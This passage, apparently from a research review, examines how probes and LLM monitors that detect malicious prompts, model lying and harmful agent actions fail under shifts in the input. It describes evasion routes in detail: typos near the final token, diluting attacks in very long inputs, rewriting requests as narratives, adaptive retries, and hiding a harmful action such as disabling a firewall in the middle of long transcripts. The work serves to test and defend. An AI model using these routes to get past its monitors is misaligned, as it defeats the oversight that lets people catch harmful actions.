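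If the typist had also dropped the "t" from "diet", the message would ask how to help the uncle die. A detector that flags this message may well be right, even though only one more letter has changed. Software that inserts typos at random will sometimes produce such a message even when the number of changed characters is limited, so testers still need to read a sample. The share of pairs that fail this check also helps in interpreting the result. For example, if 2% of labels have changed, those changes cannot explain a 12-point drop in detection.

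### A malicious-prompt probe and a few typos

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, ran a paired test on a linear probe for malicious prompts. The probe used final-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B at only the last token of the user's message. The data were 168,440 messages, about a third of them malicious, from 29 public datasets. In cross-validation on unedited messages, the probe's AUROC was 99.8%.

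They then added typos to the test messages and left the training messages unchanged. The typos included neighbouring keys hit by mistake, misplaced capitals, and wrong or missing punctuation. These typos changed an average of 3.3 characters per message, mostly near the end.

| | Unedited messages | Messages with typos |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |
| Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate | 97.4% | 85.4% |
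| Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate | 99.5% | 96.7% |

At a 1% false positive rate, typos raised the share of attacks the probe missed from 2.6% to 14.6%, while AUROC fell by about half a point. David and colleagues reset the threshold on the mistyped messages to keep the false positive rate at 1%, so the miss rate rose by 12 percentage points even after recalibration.

The paired scores show that a minority of messages account for the loss. The median change in score was about zero for both malicious and harmless messages. But for one in twenty malicious messages, the score fell by 0.49 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to take a confident detection below most thresholds.

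To check that the edits hadn't changed the requests, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the answers that three models gave to 100 prompts with and without typos. With these typos, Claude judged that Llama understood the request the same way for all 50 harmless prompts and for 98% of the malicious ones, so changed requests probably explain very little of the drop. The check is indirect, though, because it tested whether Llama still understood the message, and a person labelling the message might disagree. The 100 prompts also came from only two of the 29 datasets.

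### Why the position of a typo matters

David and colleagues explain the drop by what a typo does to the model's activations. An activation can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. At the mistyped token, the arrow turned by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length hardly changed. For an arrow x of length R that turns by an angle θ to become x′, the distance moved is

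‖x′ − x‖ ≈ 2R sin(θ/2)

A linear probe's raw score can change by at most the distance the activation moves times the length of the probe's weight vector. A turn of 50° moves the activation by 0.85R, and a turn of 5° moves it by 0.09R.

A typo's effect on the model's activations falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A single mistyped letter ten tokens before the end turned the last token's activation by 4.7°, while the last-token activations of two unrelated prompts differ by 34.6°. One typo in the middle of a message should therefore have little effect on a probe that reads the last token, but the effects of several typos near the end reach that token before they have faded.

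If this is right, the damage should depend much more on which tokens a probe uses than on how complex the probe is. The results for typos near the end fit this prediction. A small neural network on the same last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, while probes that combined tokens from the whole message lost half a point or less. David and colleagues also ran a stress test with a typo in every second word, far more than ordinary users make. The table gives the change in attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate, in points.

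| Probe | A few typos near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small network, average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Small network, learned weights over tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Small network, highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

The network that averages over all tokens was the most robust probe in the first test, which had a few typos near the end, and the least robust in the second, where half the words were wrong. A plain average can stay accurate when one stretch is damaged, but it can't give damaged words less weight when there are many of them. Probes that use learned weights or a maximum can still favour the tokens with a clear signal. A tester who ran only the first test would have chosen the probe that handles many typos worst.

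Fading may not be the whole explanation, because a typo can also make the model split a word into different tokens. The angle measurements excluded such typos but the probe tests did not, so nobody knows how much of the 12 points comes from each effect. Fading appeared in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but all the probe results come from Llama.

### Defences, and what happens to them on unseen datasets

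One defence is to switch to a probe that uses many tokens, but an operator may not want to replace a working system. David and colleagues tried two other defences that keep the linear probe. The first was to add random typos to the training messages. The retrained probe caught 93.8% of the mistyped attacks at a 1% false positive rate, recovering about 70% of the loss.

The second defence worked better. It appends about 30 tokens of neutral text to the user's message and applies the probe at the end of that text, where the disturbance from the user's typos has mostly faded. The extra computation took under 4 milliseconds for a single request, even with a message of about 1,500 tokens. David and Fomin later used a classification instruction in the same way.

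They repeated the typo test under LODO, using the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless messages. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Test and probe | Unedited | With typos | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, plain probe | 97.4% | 85.4% | −12.0 |
| Cross-validation, appended text | 99.3% | 98.7% | −0.6 |
| LODO, plain probe | 38.9% | 35.4% | −3.5 |
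| LODO, appended text | 47.2% | 42.7% | −4.5 |

On some unseen datasets, the plain probe caught almost nothing even without typos (2.4% of attacks in BIPIA), so typos could barely lower its detection rate. Its smaller drop under LODO therefore does not mean that it had become more robust. Where it still worked well, typos did about as much harm as under cross-validation. Detection fell from 82.4% to 71.2% on a collection of jailbreaks and from 93.5% to 85.4% on SafeGuard. With typos, the plain probe lost 9% of its detections under LODO and 12% under cross-validation.

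The appended text nearly eliminated the typo loss under cross-validation but did not reduce it on unseen datasets. It is still useful, because the probe with the appended text caught more mistyped attacks than the plain probe caught clean ones. However, the headline claim that it closes 95% of the gap applies only to messages from familiar sources. The two protocols cover different messages, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but a change of source evidently hurt this probe's performance far more than a few typos did.

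### How often people type like this

A paired test can show that typos lower detection, but how much the drop matters depends on how common such typos are in real attacks. If an edit lowers detection by Δ points and a share q of real attacks contain that kind of edit, the average loss in deployment is q × Δ. For the 12-point drop above, the average loss is 4.8 points if 40% of attacks contain such typos and 1.5 points if 12.5% do.

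Both shares have some basis in published counts, although neither count is of attacks. The 40% comes from *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to examine 500 messages that people had sent to a chatbot. David and colleagues cite it as the share with typos or grammatical noise, but the count also includes messages with unrelated content, so the share with typing errors may be lower. The one in eight comes from *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts that programmers had written into their code. It is extrapolated from a spelling checker's output and a hand check of 200 flagged errors.

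Neither figure is a count of typos per message. In *How do people type on mobile devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues had 37,370 volunteers copy out text and found an uncorrected error rate of 2.3%. If that is a share of characters, as is usual in such studies, a 150-character message typed on a phone would have about three errors, which would make the number of edits in the test realistic for phones. The kinds of error are also plausible, since *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018) found that slower typists in particular tend to replace letters with wrong ones. David and colleagues do not claim that the particular combination of edits matches any measured group of users. They also point out that someone could make the same errors on purpose, in which case their frequency in ordinary traffic would not predict how often they appear.

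Test messages written by a language model can hide the problem because they may contain too few errors. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks. Real users had an error rate of 9.2 on a grammar checker, compared with 2 to 3 for users simulated by GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3. Users simulated by GPT-5.2 came closer, at 6.5 to 9.9, but wrote four to fourteen times as many words per conversation as real users.

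Typo generators can imitate people more closely by using the keyboard layout of each language, since neighbouring keys differ between, say, German and English keyboards. The generator in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) does this. An operator with access to real messages can also build the pairs by correcting messages that users mistyped, so that both the errors and their frequency are real.

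### A lie detector and eight writing styles

Changing only a text's style is harder than changing only its spelling. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes meant to detect when a model is lying, using four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to give a false answer. The probes used the activation at the answer's last token. Kumar says such probes score above 0.96 AUROC on clean benchmarks, and the probes in this study scored at least 0.998.

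He then added a second instruction, to answer in one of eight styles: like a pirate, Shakespeare or a small child, or in formal academic, slangy, robotic, poetic or sarcastic language. Without retraining, the probe scored 200 honest and 200 supposedly false answers in each style.

| Model size | AUROC, no style instruction | Average over eight styles | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 | 0.820 |
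| 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 | 0.865 |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 | 0.672 |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 | 0.544 |

On the 27B model, the probe did no better than chance in any style. Its AUROC was 0.48 on both formal and casual answers, which users request much more often than pirate talk.

Kumar suggests that the probe had learned incidental differences between the honest and false answers in the neutral training data, such as hedging, length or tone. An instruction to write in a certain style overrides these differences. The larger models follow such instructions more closely, which would explain why their probes lost more performance.

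The test is only partly paired, because the question stays the same but the model writes a new answer for each style. A model playing a pirate might lie less reliably or tell a different lie, so the content can change along with the style. Rewriting the original answer in a new style would keep the content fixed, but the model would be reading a lie it had not produced, and the probe is meant to detect lies the model tells.

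### Narrow training data or model size

The results in the table suggest that lie detection gets harder as models grow, at least from 4B upwards. To test this, Kumar trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on neutral answers plus answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic), then tested them on the other four. Average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Sarcasm remained the hardest, at about 0.93 for both models.

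Kumar concludes that narrow training data, not model size, caused the failure. If the larger model's representations of lying and style had been inseparable, no training data would have let a linear probe tell lies from honest answers in a style it had never encountered. The 27B probe could do this as well as the 4B probe, so the larger model's representations did contain the information needed to detect lies.

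The evidence against model size as an explanation is strong, but the evidence for narrow training data is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, because probes trained only on neutral answers did far better in the second experiment than in the first. The table compares AUROC on the same four unseen styles.

| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, neutral training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
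| Second experiment, neutral training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, varied training data | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery at 27B therefore happened before any varied answers entered the probe's training. Kumar attributes it to a change of layer. The first probe used layer 27 of 62, and the second used layer 34, which he selected during the experiment with varied styles. He gives no such reason for the rise at 4B. Varied data may have helped to pick the better layer, but its measured effect at a fixed layer is about 0.06. That gain is still useful, because it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 8% to 2%. In the second experiment, the larger model's apparent disadvantage also disappears even without varied training, since the neutral-trained probes at 4B and 27B score almost the same.

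There is also a problem with the labels. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The true share may be higher still, since the check only searched for the expected wording: it passed one answer as a successful lie because it said "World War II" where the answer key had "WWII". The original probes separated the failed lies from honest answers just as well as the successful ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. They seem to detect that the model has been told to lie, whether or not it does. Kumar accepts that training on varied styles may have produced only a sturdier detector of that instruction. Settling the question would take examples of models that lie without being told to. (Kumar also tested transfer between kinds of lie, the subject of "Lie detectors tested on kinds of lie they were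 not trained on".)

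## Misuse probes for Gemini and the conditions of live traffic

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose their distribution shifts by considering what a probe would encounter in a real product. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, as it processes a user's input. The results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. Some of the study's harmless requests come from Google's own traffic, so it does not depend on public datasets to represent real users.

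### Conditions in training, validation and test

Besides the training and test sets, Kramár and colleagues used a validation set to choose each probe's threshold and the best of 100 training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The table shows which conditions appear in each set.

| Condition | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | One Google product | A different product, no coding | A different product, only coding |
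| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless inputs averaging over 900,000 tokens | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Automatically rewritten attacks | No | No | Yes |

The first row contains two shifts. The training traffic comes from a different product than the validation and test traffic, and the topic changes between validation and test. Coding is a sensible topic to hold out for the test set, because ordinary programming requests resemble requests for attack code more than most other traffic does. A threshold that works on recipes and holiday plans might raise many false alarms on ordinary programming requests.

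The long inputs are synthetic. To make a harmless one, Kramár and colleagues took a coding request from the traffic, had Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects, and packed the repositories' code around the request until the input was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They made the long attacks in much the same way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They left long inputs out of training because including them made it 22 times as expensive.

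Building long inputs from short requests can leak training data into the test. Kramár and colleagues removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because they contained a request that was also in the short training data. Otherwise, a probe could have done well on most of the long attacks by recognising requests it had trained on.

### Why averaging hides a short passage

A mean probe gives every token the same weight, so the effect of a harmful passage shrinks as the input grows. Suppose each harmful token scores 8, each harmless token scores −1, and the threshold is 0 (before the sigmoid). A 100-token message with 50 harmful tokens then scores 3.5, well above the threshold. If the same 50 tokens appear in an input of 900,000 tokens, the score is −0.9995, almost the same as the −1 for an entirely harmless input.

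An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each token's activation through a small neural network to get a list of numbers y_j. A learned list q then determines the token's weight, and another, v, determines what the token contributes:

score = Σ_j exp(q·y_j) (v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

This is the formula for one "head". A probe has several, each with its own q and v, and adds up their scores.

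Learned weights delay the dilution without preventing it. If each of m harmful tokens gets r times the weight of a harmless one, their share of the total weight in an input of n tokens is

share = m r / (m r + n − m)

With 50 harmful tokens and r = 150, the harmful passage gets 99% of the weight in a 100-token message but only 0.8% in a 900,000-token input. r would have to be about 18,000 for the passage to get half of the weight in the longer input. Training a probe only on short messages does little to push r that high, because 150 is more than enough for them.

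Taking a maximum avoids the problem. In the design that Kramár and colleagues chose for most of their further experiments, the probe computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. A 50-token harmful passage completely fills some of these windows, so their averages stay the same however much harmless text surrounds the passage. A simpler version takes the highest single-token score for each head.

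With a maximum, every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that each harmless ten-token stretch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold and that the stretches are independent. A 100-token message then has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, while a 900,000-token input has a 59% chance. In real text, neighbouring passages resemble each other, so the stretches are not independent and the true figures would differ, but the chance of a false alarm would still rise with length.

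The advantage of a maximum over a mean can also grow with length when texts are much shorter. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the two for detecting false claims in a model's answers. On one model, the maximum's lead in AUROC grew from 8.1 points with a 256-token limit on answers to 12.1 points with a 1,024-token limit.

### Long attacks and long harmless inputs

The table shows how probes and prompted Gemini models performed on long inputs.

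| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum over rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum over single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum over single tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
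| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The plain attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues say it flags too much on long inputs, but their results show the opposite, since it flagged none of the harmless long inputs. Diluting an attack's signal across a long input should also cause misses.

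By contrast, the 20-head maximum probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs, so a flag mostly indicated that an input was long. This happened partly because the validation set used to choose the threshold and the training run contained only short inputs. Neither choice could account for the higher maximum scores that long harmless inputs produce.

The 20-head probe would have ranked first, with no misses, if the test had lengthened only the attacks, and the plain attention probe would have ranked first, with no false alarms, if it had lengthened only the harmless inputs. Both probes are close to useless on long inputs, and only a test that applies the same shift to harmless and harmful examples can reveal this. Building both classes with the same method also keeps a detector from separating them by length alone, which it could do if only the attacks were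 long.

Tests also need to shift both classes when they vary something other than length. One older design, which takes the maximum of a moving average of token scores, missed only 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, the second-lowest rate in the study. But it flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran a public test of the same problem on 15 configurations of LLM-based safety classifiers. They inserted short harmful and harmless texts into Wikipedia passages that several safety classifiers had all judged safe. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average share of harmful texts detected fell from 76% to 25%. The share of harmless texts judged correctly fell by only 1.3 points on average, but individual results ranged from a drop of 32 points to a gain of 17. Some of the drops occurred because replies in the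 wrong format counted as errors.

To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also filled long inputs with copies of the same harmful text. Detection then fell from 85% to 68%, a loss of 18 points instead of 51, so dilution seems to cause most of the drop. But this control may understate the effect of length, because each extra copy gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm.

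A detector can be made less sensitive to length without using a maximum. Training on long inputs worked for the attention probe, at 22 times the cost. Chen and colleagues split each input into segments and flagged the whole input if the classifier flagged any segment. When they adapted the segment size to the input's length, average detection on one set of long attacks rose from 74% to 100%. That set contains no harmless inputs, so a classifier that flagged everything would also score 100%. Their mixed test set provides better evidence. On that set, the F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, rose from 65% to 82%.

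The third approach suits detectors that compare an input's activations with stored examples. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) recommends keeping a separate store of long examples for long inputs, and found that this improved results on them without harming results on short ones. (LLM monitors that read an agent's whole activity log also have trouble with length, as the section "Monitors of coding agents on very long transcripts" describes.)

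### Hard negatives in security work

Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the study's short hard negatives. They include questions about how past break-ins happened (such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax), requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and questions from students on security courses.

The multi-turn hard negatives resemble attacks in which the user's intent emerges gradually, but these conversations never become malicious. Without them in training, a probe could learn to flag any long discussion of security, because the only such discussions in its training data would be attacks.

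| Detector | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over rolling windows | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 20.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash raised fewer false alarms than the rolling-window probe on ordinary coding requests but about twice as many on short hard negatives. A test with only ordinary traffic would have made Gemini 2.5 Flash look like the more precise detector. The difference matters most to people who work in security. Someone who sends 20 short hard negatives a day would trigger the probe about once a day and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost three times.

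Ordinary requests still create most of the reviewers' work. At a false-positive rate of 0.7%, a million ordinary coding requests produce 7,000 false alarms. If hard negatives made up 1% of the traffic, they would add about 670 more. An operator therefore needs to know the false-positive rates for both kinds of request and how common security work is among its users.

The probe missed many multi-turn attacks, perhaps partly because its training set had only 41 of them, compared with 1,928 short attacks.

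### What a single weighted error hides

Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into a weighted average:

total error = Σ_i w_i e_i / Σ_i w_i

Here e_i is the error rate on dataset i, which is the false positive rate for harmless data and the miss rate for attacks. The weight w_i is 50 for ordinary harmless requests, 5 for attacks and 2 for hard negatives. They set each probe's threshold to minimize the total on the validation data, then used the same formula to compare detectors on the test data.

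These weights imply a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. Let π be the share of requests that are attacks. The expected cost per request is

(1 − π) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm + π × miss rate × cost of a miss

For this to match weights of 50 and 5, a miss must be 0.1 × (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a miss is about 1,000 times as bad. An operator with a different share of attacks, or a different view of the harm from a miss, should use different weights.

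The totals can rank detectors misleadingly. The plain attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, yet its total error is 3.53%. Another probe missed none of the long attacks and flagged 6.5% of harmless long inputs, but its total error is higher, at 4.50%. Under the formula, missing every long attack adds no more to the total than flagging 10% of one set of ordinary requests. This weighting could be reasonable if long attacks were rare, but an attacker who found the weakness would send only long attacks.

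Kramár and colleagues reported these totals, but applying the formula to their published error rates gives different values. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the formula gives 3.1% if both sets of ordinary requests have a weight of 50, while the published total is 2.04%. The individual error rates are therefore safer evidence than the totals.

The ranking also depends on the weight given to attacks. An earlier version of the study used a weight of 1, which Kramár and colleagues raised to 5 because the resulting thresholds missed too many attacks. With the lower weight, the rolling-window probe missed 70% of rewritten attacks instead of 42%. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked eighth instead of first, although it made the same errors under both weights because it has no adjustable threshold. The plain attention probe tied for third with the lower weight, even though it missed 92% of long attacks.

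An average detection rate can hide a detector's failure on one type of attack, even if all the attacks have equal weight. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts. On one Llama model, with a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, it caught an average of 74% of attacks across twelve families but only 0.2% of one family. AUROC for that family was 0.92, so neither the average nor the AUROC showed the failure.

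When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the stored malicious prompts with examples resembling the missed family, detection of that family rose to 100%. But retesting only that family would not have shown that average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to between 73% and 76%, and on a second model from 56% to between 42% and 49%.

### Known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks

The two remaining test conditions involve changes that attackers make to prompts. Kramár and colleagues created the known jailbreaks by altering their short test attacks with published methods. The resulting 17,108 prompts came from fewer than a thousand requests, so they are less varied than their number suggests. For the rewritten attacks, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each harmful request into a narrative containing it.

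Rewriting a request to get past a monitor can also make the request harmless, in which case the monitor is right to let it through. Kramár and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if it got past the monitor and produced an answer at least as harmful as a baseline. The baseline was the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. A language model compared the two answers.

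Comparing answers is a stricter check than comparing the wording of the prompts, because an attack fails it if the rewritten request is still malicious but Gemini refuses to help. It does depend on the accuracy of the language model that acts as judge. The definition of success also needs care. During an early automated search for better attacks, the search found prompts so long that they crashed the server, because a missing answer counted as a success. Kramár and colleagues then changed the rule to count it as a failure. (Tests of AI-text detectors need a different check after rewriting, described in "AI-text detectors across domains, generators and rewriting".)

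| Detector | Short attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Maximum over rolling windows | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The rolling-window probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than plain attacks, even though its training included no jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks add text to a request without changing it, which probably explains why a probe that relies on the highest-scoring passage still catches them. Rewriting the request changes that passage, and the probe's miss rate rose to 42.5%. Testing only known jailbreaks would have made the probe look robust to attackers.

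Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many rewritten attacks as the probe. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify inputs whose probe scores fell between two thresholds and the probe to classify the rest. The combination sent about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower total error than either detector alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Gemini 2.5 Flash for everything.

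Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash can only correct errors where the probe is uncertain. If the probe gives an attack a very low score, Gemini 2.5 Flash never receives it. The whole system therefore needs testing under each shift, because good results for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone do not show that the probe sends it the right cases.

### Attackers who adapt

All the detectors in the table faced the same rewritten attacks, so their miss rates don't measure how often an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked and try again would eventually succeed.

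Kramár and colleagues did try an adaptive attacker. In trials with 100 harmful requests, a language model had up to ten attempts at each and learned after every attempt whether it had passed the monitor and produced a harmful answer. They compared its success with that of ten independent first attempts. If M of N first attempts at a request succeed, the chance that at least one of T independent attempts succeeds is

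1 − (1 − M/N)^T

Independent attempts did better on average than attempts that used feedback, so Kramár and colleagues used single attempts for their test set. This shows that their attacking model made poor use of feedback, but a more skilled attacker might use it well. They do not claim robustness to adaptive attackers, and they state that their techniques do not significantly reduce such attacks.

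The formula also shows why the success rate of a single attempt can be misleading. If 4 of 20 attempts at a request succeed, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. But an average success rate of 20% across requests could also mean that one request in five always works and the others never do, in which case repeating them doesn't help the attacker. Testers should therefore report the share of requests that succeed within a stated number of attempts.

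*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection with fixed and adaptive attacks. Several defences that blocked nearly all the fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks that an automated attacker had revised after observing the results. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered 40 chosen for being vulnerable. Even so, success on half of those 40 cases is a serious weakness that the fixed test did not reveal.

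Fixed tests are still useful because they are cheap, repeatable and the same for every detector. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses only fixed attacks to keep costs down, and describes its standard as a minimal level of resilience. It builds new prompts from published methods instead of copying published prompts, since developers often block the exact wording of well-known attacks. Such tests can identify weak detectors, but a detector that passes still needs testing against an attacker who can adapt to it.

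### Limits of the Gemini study

Each long input contains one request surrounded by code. Real long inputs also include contracts, books and months of correspondence, and an attacker might spread the harmful material across the whole input, so that no ten-token window contains much of it. Chen and colleagues found that detection also fell by 33 to 41 points when the surrounding material was chat conversations, code or Chinese text. Dilution is therefore not limited to one kind of text, but these inputs were also synthetic.

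The main results cover only cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues also tried the probe designs on public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news, using one of Google's smaller models. The plain attention probe was among the best on these datasets, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. Because these tests had no shift between training and test data, they do not show whether the results for long inputs extend to other subjects. However, a developer relying on in-distribution tests like these could reasonably choose the plain attention probe and then find that it misses most long attacks.

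Many of the differences between the best detectors are within the margin of error. When Kramár and colleagues simulated repeating their selection from 100 training runs, the rolling-window probe beat a leading rival design in 51% of the simulations, about what chance would produce. The automated search that produced the rival had compared designs partly on some long inputs, so the rival's good results on long inputs are weaker evidence of generalisation.

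Some of the test sets are also small. The published error rates for multi-turn hard negatives are all consistent with a set of only 61 conversations. If that is its size, the rolling-window probe's 11.5% rate represents seven false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%. The large differences are much more reliable. Neither the 88% miss rate on long attacks nor the 82% false positive rate on 812 harmless long inputs can be due to chance.

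Nobody outside Google can repeat the study, because the traffic, the attacks and Gemini's activations are private. Chen and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers can at least check the effect of length on public classifiers. An operator with its own traffic can copy the study's design, for example by setting a threshold on requests from one product and measuring false alarms on requests from another.

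## Monitors of coding agents on very long transcripts

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands, often for hundreds of steps. Companies use LLM monitors to read the transcripts and flag harmful actions. In the earlier Gemini study, most activation probes trained on short messages did badly on long inputs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM monitor, missed no more long attacks than short ones. Two studies from 2026 found that LLM monitors of agents do get worse as transcripts grow, but the studies report opposite errors.

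### Adding harmless work around a harmful action

Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, point out that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely contain any above 100,000. They built longer tests in two ways. First, they inserted a single, obviously harmful command into a real transcript from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Second, they took transcripts from the MonitorBench benchmark in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, and lengthened them with harmless Claude Code work. The harmful actions in MonitorBench are subtler, so they are harder to spot at any length.

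The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each received a whole transcript and instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to review its own agents' work, then answered true or false. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

Adding 800,000 tokens of harmless work before the MonitorBench transcripts made the monitors miss the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often. How serious this is depends on the original miss rate. A thirtyfold increase means the monitor originally missed at most 3.3% of cases, while a twofold increase could be from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%. Every monitor also missed some of the obvious commands in long transcripts.

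Martin and Roger did not measure the false positive rates precisely, so they warn against ranking the three models by these results. The imprecision also makes it harder to tell why the monitors missed harmful transcripts. A monitor may have become worse at distinguishing harmful transcripts from harmless ones, or it may just have become less likely to flag any long transcript, harmful or not. Because the monitors answer only true or false, testers can't calculate an AUROC to decide between these explanations, and would need an accurate false positive rate at each length.

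### Position, reasoning and reminders

The monitors had the most trouble with harmful actions in the middle of a transcript. When a monitor answered without reasoning first, adding 500,000 tokens of harmless work before a MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it reduced detection to 5%. Detection fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. A test that adds all the harmless work at the front will probably overstate monitors' performance, because it leaves the harmful action near the end, where they find it more easily.

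More reasoning usually improved detection, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it when the harmless work came first, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the extra reasoning that Martin and Roger allowed it. Reasoning also helped Gemini in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models judge each step of an agent's work. Its accuracy on the longest quarter of the transcripts fell substantially without reasoning but stayed fairly stable with it.

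Martin and Roger also tried inserting a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor to look for malicious actions. They had noticed that the models recognised an obvious harmful command if the transcript stopped right after it. The reminders helped the monitors catch obvious commands, but not the subtler MonitorBench actions with 300,000 tokens of harmless work on each side.

Running the monitor repeatedly as the transcript grows also increased detection, because the monitor then reads each action soon after it happens. But each extra run can cause a false alarm, so an operator should measure the false positive rate per transcript, not per run.

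Fine-tuning gave the least encouraging result. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts with short synthetic attacks, which greatly improved its detection of similar attacks but made no significant difference on MonitorBench. Training on invented company records, such as spending approvals, helped slightly with the obvious commands but made the model worse on MonitorBench. A remedy for failures on long transcripts therefore needs testing on kinds of behaviour that its developers did not use to build it.

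### Harmless transcripts that look suspicious

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. The original transcripts typically have 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues inserted extra email and file searches to lengthen them, some to more than 50,000 tokens. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, then rated how suspicious each transcript was on a scale from 1 to 5.

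The harmful versions contained one of four violations: a payment to the wrong address, a payment to someone who did not hold the role the user had named, several payments that together broke a limit, or a payment the user had ruled out. Each had a harmless counterpart without the violation. The main measure is the suspicion gap,

Δ = μ_malicious − μ_benign

where μ_malicious and μ_benign are the average scores of the harmful and harmless transcripts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with general instructions, the gap shrank to about zero above 50,000 tokens.

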